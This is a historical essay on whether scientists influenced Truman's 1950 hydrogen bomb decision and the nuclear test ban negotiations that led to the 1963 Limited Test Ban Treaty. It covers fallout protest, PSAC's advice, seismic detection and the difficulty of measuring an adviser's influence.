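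Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's opinion was likely to settle their recommendation. Truman also forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public, after a senator mentioned it on television and the *Washington Post* picked up the story.

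The three met on 22 December and quarrelled so badly that Acheson decided to deal with the other two separately. Acheson had also consulted Oppenheimer and Conant, but he could not understand how American restraint would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer left their conversation expecting to lose.

Meanwhile, Johnson sent Truman a paper by the Joint Chiefs dated 13 January. They estimated that making a single weapon and finding out whether it worked would cost $100 million to $200 million. They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and answered the moral objection by saying that war itself was immoral. By 19 January, twelve days before his own committee reported, Truman had told Acheson that the paper made sense and had all but made his decision.

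Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met for the second time on 31 January, signed a recommendation to go ahead and took it straight to the White House. The meeting there lasted seven minutes, and Truman cut short Lilienthal's explanation of his doubts. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when all three nodded he said that in that case there was no choice. Acheson's assistant recorded this exchange, probably from Acheson's account.

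In the announcement, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. His instructions to Lilienthal, in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (Truman, 1950), were narrower. The commission was to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible, and would settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department.

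The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, had spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered the commission to prepare to produce hydrogen bombs without waiting for scientists to show that they could make one.

### Two decisions, in January and March

Schilling (1961), in *The H-Bomb Decision*, described the outcome as a way "to decide without actually choosing". The papers of 31 January support this, since each adviser could believe at the time that he had kept some choice open. Acheson had drafted a paragraph that explicitly put off any decision about production, but removed it when Johnson objected. Lilienthal signed in return for a general review of strategy, which he had hoped would delay the bomb. The review instead produced NSC-68, the policy paper that became the standard case for an uncompromising cold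 war.

Schilling's description fits the order of 10 March much less well, because Truman was then committing the country to making the weapon if it worked. The historian Rosenberg (1979), in *American Atomic Strategy and the Hydrogen Bomb Decision*, treats military planning as central. According to Galison and Bernstein's summary, he gives most weight to two studies of what an atomic air offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. The second study's bleak findings probably made a more powerful bomb look useful. It is dated 10 February 1950, so it can help explain the March order but came too late to influence the January one.

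Historians have said less about the chance for advice to change policy in the weeks between the two orders. On 27 February, eleven days before Truman's March order, Oppenheimer told State and Defense Department officials that if Soviet scientists had made progress with what Fuchs gave them, they were "marvelous indeed". He meant that Fuchs could have learned little about how to build a Super, because nobody at Los Alamos had known how. Oppenheimer was speaking to the right departments on a technical question within his own field, but his reassurance made no visible difference, and the fear that Fuchs had given away something vital helped to bring about the March order.

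### Whom the scientists did influence

Galison and Bernstein call Truman's January decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his worries about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson. They conclude that neither side's scientists swayed Truman or Acheson. But they trace the hydrogen bomb itself to the scientific community. A few physicists had kept the idea alive since the war, while industry had no great stake in it and even the armed services did not lobby very hard before Truman decided.

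Both conclusions can be true if the scientists influenced when Truman faced the question but not how he answered it. He had probably never considered the Super before October 1949, and the campaign by Strauss, Lawrence and Teller brought it to him within weeks of the Soviet test. But somebody would probably have raised it fairly soon without them, because the Joint Committee's staff had already included an all-out effort on the Super in a list of 23 possible improvements to the nuclear arsenal.

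The advocates may also have influenced Truman indirectly. They pressed their case in the Pentagon that October, and Truman later found the Joint Chiefs' paper convincing. But the chiefs hardly needed physicists to persuade them that the Soviet Union should not be the only country with the hydrogen bomb.

The answer to Truman's question at the seven-minute meeting did depend on scientific judgement. All three advisers could say that the Soviet Union was able to build a Super partly because nobody had told them it was impossible, and the committee most opposed to the weapon had put the chances of building one above even. Robert Serber, a Berkeley physicist who spoke to that committee in October, was already convinced that the Super as then designed would never work, but he was there to discuss Lawrence's proposed reactor and was pleased not to have to discuss the bomb.

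Serber was right about the design. By mid-1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others had shown how hard it would be to ignite, and the project had no clear way forward until Ulam and Teller found a new approach in 1951. If the committee had reported in October that no workable design existed, Truman would probably still have ordered a feasibility study, the natural response to such a report. But he would have had more trouble justifying an order six weeks later to prepare for production. The advisers who wanted to stop the Super may have weakened their case by being too optimistic about the physics.

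The opponents had some effect on the work after the decision. In March 1950 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained that theorists were reluctant to come because men such as Oppenheimer and Bethe showed no enthusiasm. He wanted Oppenheimer to be more than neutral. Teller made a similar complaint to McMahon's staff. The opponents' silence may have slowed recruitment until the Korean War began in June, when Bethe agreed to help, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. It is less clear that slower recruitment delayed the bomb, because the laboratory needed a good idea for the design more than it needed staff.

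### The proposal that nobody put to Truman

In 1982, in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy argued that Truman chose correctly on the issue as his advisers presented it. Bundy reasoned that if America alone held back, the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway, and no president could have survived that politically. But he thought the advisers had presented the issue too narrowly, as a choice between racing to build the weapon and promising never to build it.

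Bundy's alternative was a ban on thermonuclear tests. Each government would agree not to set off any explosion whose thermonuclear reactions were large enough to reach the international atmosphere. Both could continue theoretical research, so the United States would not fall behind while it waited for an answer. Inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had always refused to admit, would be unnecessary because aircraft like the one that had detected the Soviet test in September could also detect a violation. Bundy admitted that the details owed something to hindsight, but he insisted that the essential idea was in Fermi and Rabi's opinion and that one more discussion might have turned their pledge into a test ban.

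Drafting a treaty would have been harder than he suggested. The same committee had unanimously supported the booster, which burned a little thermonuclear fuel and was due for a test in 1951. A treaty would have had to either ban the booster too or distinguish a boosted atomic bomb from a small hydrogen bomb. The device used in the first Soviet test to involve fusion, in 1953, would have been hard to classify as either.

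Bundy gave several reasons why the idea got no further, including secrecy. George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the question, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had, and never asked. The members of the General Advisory Committee agreed to keep their recommendations to themselves, and left others to decide who would read them. Rabi later regretted that they had gone home and left the lobbying to the other side. Truman wanted to act before a public debate could pressure him into a decision, so he needed an answer in January whether or not the staff had finished their work.

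The staff work was also narrow. Truman's naval aide had suggested giving the three advisers a staff of people like Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant, but they got officials who kept to the business of their own agencies. A test ban did not belong to any one agency, since its merits depended on both the physics of detection and what Moscow would accept. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to say more about it. McMahon directed the Joint Committee's staff that autumn to study the hydrogen bomb in relation to international control, but the published study appeared in 1950, and in the meantime he was pressing Truman to build the bomb.

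Bundy named polarization as another cause, meaning that the participants had come to see each other as enemies. He suspected that disgust with the lobbying by Lawrence, Teller and Strauss drove Oppenheimer into total opposition when he might have looked for a compromise. Lilienthal thought Strauss fought unfairly, and he was worn out after a summer of congressional hearings. Hewlett and Duncan relate that a senator accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" during those hearings.

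This explanation works better for Lilienthal than for Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer later told an interviewer that Conant had flatly refused to accept the weapon and expected churches and other groups to support a firm stand. Bundy himself reports that Oppenheimer understood the Fermi–Rabi idea and warned Kennan about such proposals. Oppenheimer thought anything weaker than the American control plan of 1946 would cause too much argument inside the government to win approval in time. He seems to have considered the compromise and rejected it as impractical.

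Bundy's last reason was Truman's way of making decisions. The president passed the question to three busy men, accepted their two-page answer and did not read the analysis behind it. Bundy considered this an abdication. Acheson might have made up for it, but there is no evidence that he ever studied the Fermi–Rabi proposal, and he treated public and congressional opinion as fixed.

Public opinion was less settled than Acheson assumed. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent approved of building the bomb, but about half of the same people would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for international control before going ahead and 23 per cent did not, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. If Truman had made an offer to Moscow while research continued, he would have had a good deal of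 public support, but McMahon and his allies in Congress would have been harder to satisfy.

### Would it have been safe to wait?

Strauss believed Truman had acted just in time, because the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion came less than a year after the first American one. York tested this belief by working out what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. He assumed the Americans would have followed the rest of the committee's advice and kept improving their atomic bombs.

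In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York starts from the test results. In November 1952 the United States tested its first true superbomb, with a force of ten million tons of TNT, and an atomic bomb that used no fusion, with a force of 500,000 tons. The Soviet test of August 1953 burned some thermonuclear fuel but was probably less powerful than that atomic bomb. The Soviet Union did not test a superbomb of several million tons until November 1955.

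In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its superbomb in November 1955. The United States would have detected fusion in the Soviet test of August 1953 and started a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one did after March 1950, the first American superbomb would have exploded in April 1956, five months after the Soviet one. York thought faster computers and the results of the booster test would probably have shortened the gap or even closed it. He concluded that five months would not have mattered, because a country needs several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had the greater production capacity.

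York thought a longer Soviet delay more likely. Without the American test of 1952 to show that a much bigger bomb was possible, and its radioactive debris to hint at how the bomb worked, the Soviet Union might have needed until 1957 or 1958. But the debris apparently taught Soviet scientists nothing. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that colleagues had collected snow to analyse the debris in it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The news that the Americans had succeeded may still have spurred Soviet scientists on.

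The worst case does not depend on the debris, so York's main conclusion still holds. Bundy accepted it as a technical matter, but pointed out that voters would not have forgiven a president who let the Soviet Union get the hydrogen bomb first, even if its lead was only a few months and did no harm. This is a strong objection to the majority's promise never to build the bomb, but a much weaker one to a test ban, because Truman could have blamed Moscow and resumed work if the Soviet Union had broken the agreement.

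### Would Stalin have agreed?

York thought delay had much less than an even chance of leading to a lasting agreement. His main hope was that the hydrogen bomb might then have been invented after Stalin's death in 1953, when Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were both more interested in limiting weapons, could have dealt with it.

Soviet evidence has made an agreement in 1950 seem even less likely. The historian David Holloway had access to Soviet participants and sources that Bundy lacked in 1982. His *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) showed that serious Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began well before Truman's decision. In 1948, Sakharov joined a group of theorists working on it. He wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. If the United States had stopped work, he believed,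 they would have seen the halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it.

Sakharov did not attend Stalin's private discussions and was writing some forty years later. But he knew the programme from the inside and had become a leading advocate of disarmament and human rights, so he had little reason to make Stalin's government look more aggressive than it was. His testimony seriously undermines the majority's hope of leading by example, for which neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons.

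It bears less directly on a mutual test ban. Stalin might have refused to sign one, or he might have signed it, continued the research and tested when his scientists were ready. Either way, the Americans would have kept their own research and their large stock of atomic bombs, and on York's timetable they could have caught up. Truman would have risked little by offering a ban, even if the chance of success was small. With better advice, he might well have included the offer in his January announcement. But both countries would still have got the hydrogen bomb unless the Soviet Union had had a different leader.

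### Vannevar Bush's attempt in 1952

A test ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only if governments agreed to it before the first successful test. Bundy knew of only one person after Fermi and Rabi, Vannevar Bush, who saw this and acted on it with any energy. In early 1952, with the first American test due that autumn, Bush tried to persuade the government to postpone it and seek an agreement first. Bundy was well placed to know, since he was secretary of the arms panel on which Bush served.

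Bush had better access than Fermi or Rabi had ever sought. He respected the secrecy rules, as he had in 1944, and took his case privately to Acheson. The proposal was also clearer than the one in the minority opinion, because it named a particular test and a deadline for the government's decision. Acheson would not take it up. The Teller–Ulam design had turned a doubtful idea into a working programme, American troops were fighting in Korea, and Acheson thought the test now had too much momentum to stop. Bundy thought Acheson was almost surely right.

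Bush's failure suggests that the Fermi–Rabi proposal needed more than a clear statement and a hearing. It does not prove that the same proposal would have failed in 1949, when there was no working design to give up and no test to cancel. In 1952 nobody took Bush's argument to Truman. Truman did hear a separate suggestion to delay the test until after the presidential election, but he rejected it because he thought it would let politics affect a matter of national security. The test took place on 1 November, three days before the vote.

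## The test ban: did scientists bring it about?

In 1952 Vannevar Bush could not persuade the secretary of state to postpone a hydrogen bomb test. Six years later President Eisenhower suspended all American tests, about six months after the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) advised him that a halt would serve the country's interests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 banning tests everywhere except underground. Writers on science advice often cite the test ban as the clearest success of scientists working inside government. But Eisenhower had been looking for a way to stop testing since 1954, and his advisers had spent most of their effort on underground tests, the only ones that were really hard to detect, which the treaty left out.

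### Fallout and Pauling's petition

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini with a force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Scientists then began to argue in public about fallout, especially strontium-90, which the body stores in bone because it is chemically similar to calcium.

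Much of the argument was about how to present a small risk, and both sides' calculations could be correct. The Atomic Energy Commission and its supporters pointed out that testing added only a small fraction to the radiation people already received from nature and medical X-rays. Critics assumed that even small doses did some harm, multiplied that harm by the world's population, and arrived at thousands of deaths.

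The government took the public's fear seriously. In 1956 an army general testified that fallout from an attack on the Soviet Union might kill hundreds of millions of Europeans if the wind blew the wrong way. According to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the White House then asked the commission for a statement on "clean" bombs, which produced less fallout. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, hoped the statement would also reduce public pressure to end testing. He announced that recent tests had taught the commission much of importance "from a humanitarian aspect", and critics ridiculed the phrase.

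Linus Pauling drafted a petition in May 1957 calling for an international agreement to stop tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks, and in January 1958 he presented it to the United Nations with more than 9,000 names from over forty countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957) lists other appeals that year from Albert Schweitzer, the World Council of Churches, Japanese biologists and British trade unions with eight million members. The federation itself gave more weight to another reason for a ban, that it might lead to disarmament.

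By the following spring even the commission's advisers were worried. According to a note to one of John Foster Dulles's memoranda, they reported on 7 May 1958 that widespread uneasiness was bringing the country close to a crisis over whether it could continue testing. They thought the uneasiness was often based on exaggeration.

### Lawrence and Teller at the White House

On 24 June 1957 Strauss brought Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and their Livermore colleague Mark Mills to see Eisenhower. American diplomats in London were then offering the Soviet Union a temporary halt to tests. The physicists told the president that they could already build a hydrogen bomb with 95 per cent less fallout, but would probably need another four or five years of testing to make the rest negligible.

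Their promise of a clean bomb left out how heavy it would be. Herken's notes to chapter 19 of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* show that Herbert York, then director of Livermore, had calculated in October 1956 that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, which would have made it a poor missile warhead.

The meeting did not immediately change the American offer. Eisenhower told reporters that week that he had some qualms but would still try to negotiate a test ban under strict conditions. The London talks failed in September, mainly because the West would suspend tests only as part of a wider agreement. By the autumn Eisenhower was telling the Japanese prime minister that the free world's security depended to a great degree on knowledge gained from the tests. The physicists had given him a respectable reason to continue testing, but a test ban had little chance that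 year anyway.

Other weapons scientists disagreed with the three. In July the Los Alamos chapter of the federation, which had more than fifty members, wrote to Eisenhower that technical improvements in the means of war were insignificant compared with reducing the risk of war. But its members could only write to the president, whom Strauss could see in person. Two weeks after the letter, according to *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1957), Eisenhower put off deciding on the next year's Pacific tests, called Hardtack, until he had heard Strauss's opinion.

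### PSAC's advice of April 1958

The physicist Isidor Rabi gave Eisenhower the opposite advice in October 1957, arguing that a halt would preserve the American lead in warheads. In January the National Security Council ordered a technical study. Hans Bethe led the study group, which had members from PSAC, the Defense Department, the commission and the Central Intelligence Agency. The State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* concluded that a monitoring system could detect all but some small underground tests. The group could not agree on whether stopping tests would help or hurt the United States militarily.

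PSAC took up that question in April and decided that a halt after Hardtack would help. On 26 April, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, defended this conclusion before the secretary of state and four outside advisers on disarmament, according to a meeting record enclosed with *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958). Killian said the United States would be ahead in warheads at the end of Hardtack and questioned whether marginal improvements justified five more years of tests. His committee also feared that Moscow would propose a ban on missile tests while the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and thought that stopping nuclear tests soon would make such a proposal harder.

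Strauss replied that the danger to humanity came from nuclear war, not from tests. He said a halt would leave the Soviet Union with proven warheads of up to four megatons and the United States without a clean warhead for defence against missiles. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, accepted that America was ahead but said the two countries needed different weapons, so a halt would not affect them equally.

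Dulles was thinking mainly about allies. He asked whether further refinements were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and said the country might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years. Some of the outside advisers supported a halt for an even more tactical reason. They wanted to announce it early so that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, could not use the issue to force a summit meeting.

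In a State Department memorandum dated 30 April 1958, Dulles recommended that Eisenhower agree to a suspension with inspection. He called Killian's argument that more testing would help the Soviet Union more than the United States "persuasive", but he based his recommendation on the political losses from further testing, which he thought outweighed any small military gain. Historians would most hope to find PSAC's influence in this document, but Dulles treated its argument as a secondary reason.

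### Did Eisenhower need persuading?

Eisenhower's earlier statements suggest that PSAC did not give him the idea of a test ban. In the spring of 1954 he told the National Security Council that he saw no final answer to nuclear war if both sides just kept making bigger and better weapons. He called this prospect a matter of despair and objected to taking a purely negative view of a proposed halt to testing. On 17 April 1958 he told Killian that Teller, Lawrence and Mills had never completely convinced him that tests had to continue.

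The second remark is less reliable, because Killian had just told Eisenhower that PSAC supported a halt, and people easily remember having had doubts about advice they are about to reject. The 1954 record does not have this problem, but Dulles and Strauss advised against a halt that summer, and Eisenhower accepted their advice.

Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, concludes that Eisenhower strongly wanted an agreement throughout. Greene blames the long delay on Strauss and a small group of physicists, who controlled the technical advice that reached the president until PSAC gave him another source. *Eisenhower's Scientists*, an article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, describes a similar process more generally, in which scientists without access to leaders wait for an opportunity, such as the shock of Sputnik, then discredit the experts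 who have the leaders' attention and take their place.

One reviewer expected Greene's conclusions to be controversial because of what they imply about Eisenhower's control of his government. There is good reason to object to them, since Eisenhower had appointed Strauss and could have consulted Bethe or Rabi at any time. If he let one adviser block a test ban for four years, perhaps he wanted it less strongly than Greene believes. A summary of Bundy's *Danger and Survival* in The New York Review of Books makes a related criticism, that Eisenhower worried about nuclear war but did not do enough to get a ban.

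Dulles's first proposal for a halt is a better test of PSAC's influence, because he made it before the committee had reached its conclusion. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* includes an attached draft announcement that Eisenhower did not intend to authorise any tests for two years after Hardtack. Dulles wanted to act before an expected Soviet announcement. Strauss offered an alternative, and they dropped Dulles's proposal. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing. On 22 August Eisenhower offered a one-year suspension, renewable each year, although the Defense Department and the commission still objected.

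So the government may well have needed PSAC to approve a halt, though not to consider one. Between March and August, PSAC gave Eisenhower scientific grounds for overruling the Pentagon. Over the same months, though, the Soviet halt made continued American testing look bad, Strauss left office, the Hardtack tests in the Pacific ended, and Congress allowed Britain to receive American weapons information, which made the British less anxious to go on testing. Eisenhower's offer is most directly connected with a different group of scientists. He made it the day after experts from both sides, meeting in Geneva, had agreed that a ban could be monitored.

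### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most explosions in the atmosphere, and aircraft could collect the debris. An underground explosion might release no debris, so monitors would have to rely on the waves it sent through the ground. Thousands of earthquakes send out similar waves every year.

The best method in 1958 for telling an explosion from an earthquake used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should push the ground up at every station. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground up in some directions and pulls it down in others. If even a few stations clearly recorded a downward first movement, the event was an earthquake. But background vibration could hide the first movement of a weak signal, in which case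 nobody could tell which it was.

Bethe's group estimated that with about 45 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, monitors could identify 88 per cent of the roughly 2,500 disturbances above a certain size that occurred there and in China each year, leaving about 300 unexplained. Above a larger size, about 35 would be left unexplained. (The government has still not released the two sizes.) For the whole system, including instruments for detecting explosions in the air, the group wanted about 70 stations in the two countries. Inspectors would have to go to the site of each unexplained event and drill for radioactive samples, and finding the right place to drill would be difficult.

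The CIA's member thought a much smaller system would be enough. It might miss a single small test, but the Soviet Union would need a series of tests to develop a weapon, and each one would add to the risk of being caught. The disagreement was only partly technical, because seismologists could estimate the chance of detecting a test but not how high that chance had to be to deter Khrushchev. At the April meeting, Strauss also predicted that American negotiators would give way on the number of stations, going from 70 to 50, then 25, then 10. John McCloy, one of the outside advisers, replied that even ten would be worth having because getting Moscow to accept inspection would be a political gain.

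### The Geneva system

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. James Fisk, a PSAC member, led the American delegation. Lawrence was also a delegate, but he fell ill at the conference and died in August. The Western scientists calculated that about 650 control posts around the world would be needed to monitor explosions as small as one kiloton, the equivalent of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet scientists wanted about 110 posts. The two sides compromised on a network of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, intended to monitor explosions as small as five kilotons. The scientists expected between 20 and 100 events a year above that size to remain unidentified and need inspection.

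The five-kiloton figure rested on very little evidence. The United States had fired only one fully contained underground test, Rainier, an explosion of less than two kilotons in September 1957. Bethe's group had warned in March that nobody understood well enough how an explosion's size related to its seismic signal, and that other explosions might produce weaker signals than Rainier. The group asked for more tests to find out.

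The United States fired those tests in Nevada in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the Geneva experts had expected to detect explosions of five kilotons or more with 80 to 90 per cent confidence. The new data raised that threshold to 20 kilotons. Explosions of a given size produced weaker signals than expected, and the first movement was harder to see at long distances. American officials estimated that the number of unidentified events above five kilotons would rise about tenfold.

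Teller claimed to have foreseen this. Strauss wrote in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (10 December 1958) that Teller had visited him that day and recalled warning him in July that the American delegation knew too little about detecting underground tests. Teller was right about the delegation, but he was speaking after the October explosions, so the memorandum cannot prove that he gave the warning in July.

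### The big hole

Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how a country might hide a much larger test. An ordinary underground explosion crushes and cracks the surrounding rock, which produces a strong seismic wave. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. Its pressure is then too low to break the rock, which moves only slightly and springs back.

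In Latter's theory, a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. A 20-kiloton explosion would then look like one of less than a tenth of a kiloton, far below anything the Geneva network could identify. Small experiments with ordinary explosives in a Louisiana salt mine soon confirmed the principle. In 1966 a nuclear test in a salt cavity in Mississippi weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.

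Hiding even a five-kiloton test would have required a cavity about 85 metres across, deep underground, and the cheater would have had to dispose of the excavated material without attracting notice. PSAC's members thought such a violation unlikely and of limited military value. But whenever detection instruments improved, officials who opposed a ban could now argue that a bigger cavity would still hide a test. Bethe had to explain the theory to Soviet scientists at Geneva late in 1959, and later wrote that he had been deeply embarrassed, since it implied that their government would go to absurd lengths to cheat.

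Other scientists were finding ways to improve the system. A panel under Lloyd Berkner reported in 1959 that more seismometers at each post, along with unstaffed stations between the posts, could recover much of the lost capability against ordinary underground tests. From 1960 a research programme called Project Vela put large sums into seismology. The American position changed as follows:

| Date | Technical judgement | What the United States sought |
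|---|---|---|
| March 1958 | About 300 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union and China, or 35 above a larger size | About 70 stations there, with inspectors free to visit any suspicious site |
| August 1958 | 20 to 100 unidentified events a year above 5 kilotons | 160 to 170 land posts worldwide, with inspection of unidentified events |
| January 1959 | The same confidence only above 20 kilotons, and about ten times as many unidentified events above 5 | More inspections, or a ban that left out underground tests |
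| February 1960 | Small explosions still too hard to identify | A ban only above seismic magnitude 4.75 (about 20 kilotons), with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union |
| May 1961 | Little change | 12 to 20 inspections a year |
| Late 1962 | Vela found fewer confusing Soviet earthquakes, and instruments outside the country worked better than expected | 8 to 10 inspections a year and no foreign-staffed posts |
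| February 1963 | Little change | 7 inspections a year |

The early American demands for inspections followed the science fairly closely, but the later ones did not. Between late 1962 and February 1963, the United States lowered its demand from eight or ten inspections to seven, although no discovery in those months showed that seven would deter a cheater as well. American negotiators were trying to get closer to the Soviet figure, which was three in 1960 and two or three in December 1962.

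### The negotiations of 1959 and 1960

Dulles wanted to keep the Hardtack II results from the Soviet delegation and let the talks fail over Moscow's demand for a veto on inspections, but the government released the results in January 1959. The Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the 1958 figures and suspected that the Americans were looking for an excuse to leave. Eisenhower still wanted a ban on all tests, but John McCone, who had replaced Strauss, proposed banning only atmospheric tests.

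Historians usually credit George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, with the threshold plan that the United States proposed in February 1960. Eisenhower seems to have had a similar idea. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower asking Killian, apparently in early 1959, to consider a halt covering only atmospheric tests and underground tests above a certain size. Kistiakowsky made this a workable proposal by adding a seismic measure and a joint research programme, but he did not have to persuade Eisenhower of the principle.

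In March the Soviet Union agreed to discuss a treaty on these lines if both sides also stopped smaller tests. Negotiators were arguing about how long that additional halt should last when, on 1 May, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane. The summit planned for that month collapsed. Eisenhower had the U-2 built on the recommendation of his scientific advisers. The plane was one of their greatest successes, but its loss hurt the chances of a test ban, which they also wanted. The two governments might have failed to agree anyway, since they had not settled the number of inspections either.

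The suspension of tests lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed two weeks later.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

By early 1963 Kennedy was asking for seven inspections a year and Khrushchev was offering no more than three. Part of the problem was a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept inspection and that the Americans had then asked for more.

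Neither leader had much room to compromise. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban even with seven inspections, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed one. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. On 2 July he said he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. Such a ban needed no inspectors, because each country could use its own instruments to detect the other's tests in the air, in space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days.

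The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August allowed underground explosions. The New York Review of Books, in a review of a book about Bethe and Oppenheimer, oddly connects it with Bethe's "essential technical advice about the detection of underground explosions". That work was essential to the complete ban that he and most of PSAC wanted but did not get. The treaty was much closer to what McCone, who opposed a complete ban, had proposed in January 1959.

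The scientists had helped to create this difficulty by making the ban depend on detection. In 1958 they answered Strauss's strongest objection by arguing that monitors could catch violations, and this made negotiation possible. But once officials accepted that a treaty needed reliable detection, each new doubt about the instruments became an argument against the ban. The advisers could reduce the uncertainty, but they could not show that the remaining risk was acceptable. That depended on how much a few secret tests would matter and how far the United States could trust the Soviet Union, and senators had no reason to defer to seismologists on either question.

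Better science in 1958 would not necessarily have produced a complete ban. During the debate over the new data in January 1959, Dulles thought there was "not one chance in a hundred" that Moscow would accept the controls Washington considered necessary. Robert Lovett, one of the outside advisers at the April 1958 meeting, had predicted months before the new data existed that the Soviet Union would refuse adequate inspection. If the Geneva experts had correctly predicted from the start that they could identify only explosions above 20 kilotons, Eisenhower might have been slower to suspend tests, but the treaty might have been easier to finish.

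### Protest and superpower politics

Historians who look beyond the advisers explain the treaty differently. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) follows the 1954–1960 argument over fallout and credits public fear with putting a ban on the government's agenda. Lawrence Wittner goes further in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), arguing that a worldwide protest movement pushed reluctant governments into both suspending tests and signing the treaty. Vojtech Mastny, in a 2008 article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, focuses more on what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted from each other after the Cuban missile crisis, and asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for a broader settlement.

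The American documents support Wittner's account of 1958. Dulles and Eisenhower agreed that the real danger was nuclear weapons rather than tests, but that public opinion demanded a halt to testing. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Pauling and the protest groups more credit for the treaty than he gave the arms control specialists inside the government, though he had good reason to favor the specialists. The public's fear of fallout also helps to explain the treaty's form, since it banned the tests that spread radioactive dust and allowed those that mostly did not.

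Protest explains the date less well. Demonstrations and petitions had been going on for years by 1963, and they had not stopped the Soviet Union from resuming tests in 1961, when it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which made an agreement with the West more attractive to him. Mastny's emphasis on politics fits the timing better than an explanation based on scientists, whose main technical arguments had hardly changed since the previous year.

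Scientists also contributed to the protest. Without Pauling and others who measured strontium-90 and explained its effects, people might have feared nuclear war just as much but would have had much less reason to object to tests. The scientists who campaigned publicly therefore have a strong claim to have influenced the atmospheric ban. The insiders have a better claim to the 1958 suspension of testing, which Wang connects with PSAC's general scepticism about what new weapons could achieve. Killian's committee told Eisenhower that he could stop testing without giving up much, which Strauss and Teller had denied, so it did not have to argue that testing was dangerous.

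The insiders' broader aim was to slow weapons development, and they largely failed. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

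## What evidence would show that an adviser changed a decision

In 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) recommended a halt to nuclear tests, and Eisenhower halted them. That sequence alone doesn't show that the committee changed his decision. Eisenhower may have appointed advisers who already shared his views, or they may have recommended only what they thought he would accept. The Soviet halt and public fear of fallout might also have led him to stop the tests without any advice.

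Political scientists who study lobbying have the same difficulty. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviewed three methods: reconstructing the steps from lobbying to decision, asking people who they think was influential, and measuring how close the outcome came to what each group wanted. The last method can be very misleading, because a group may get what it wants when somebody else did the persuading. Researchers know little about how often groups succeed without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examines this using a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems, including some whose organisations hardly lobbied at all.

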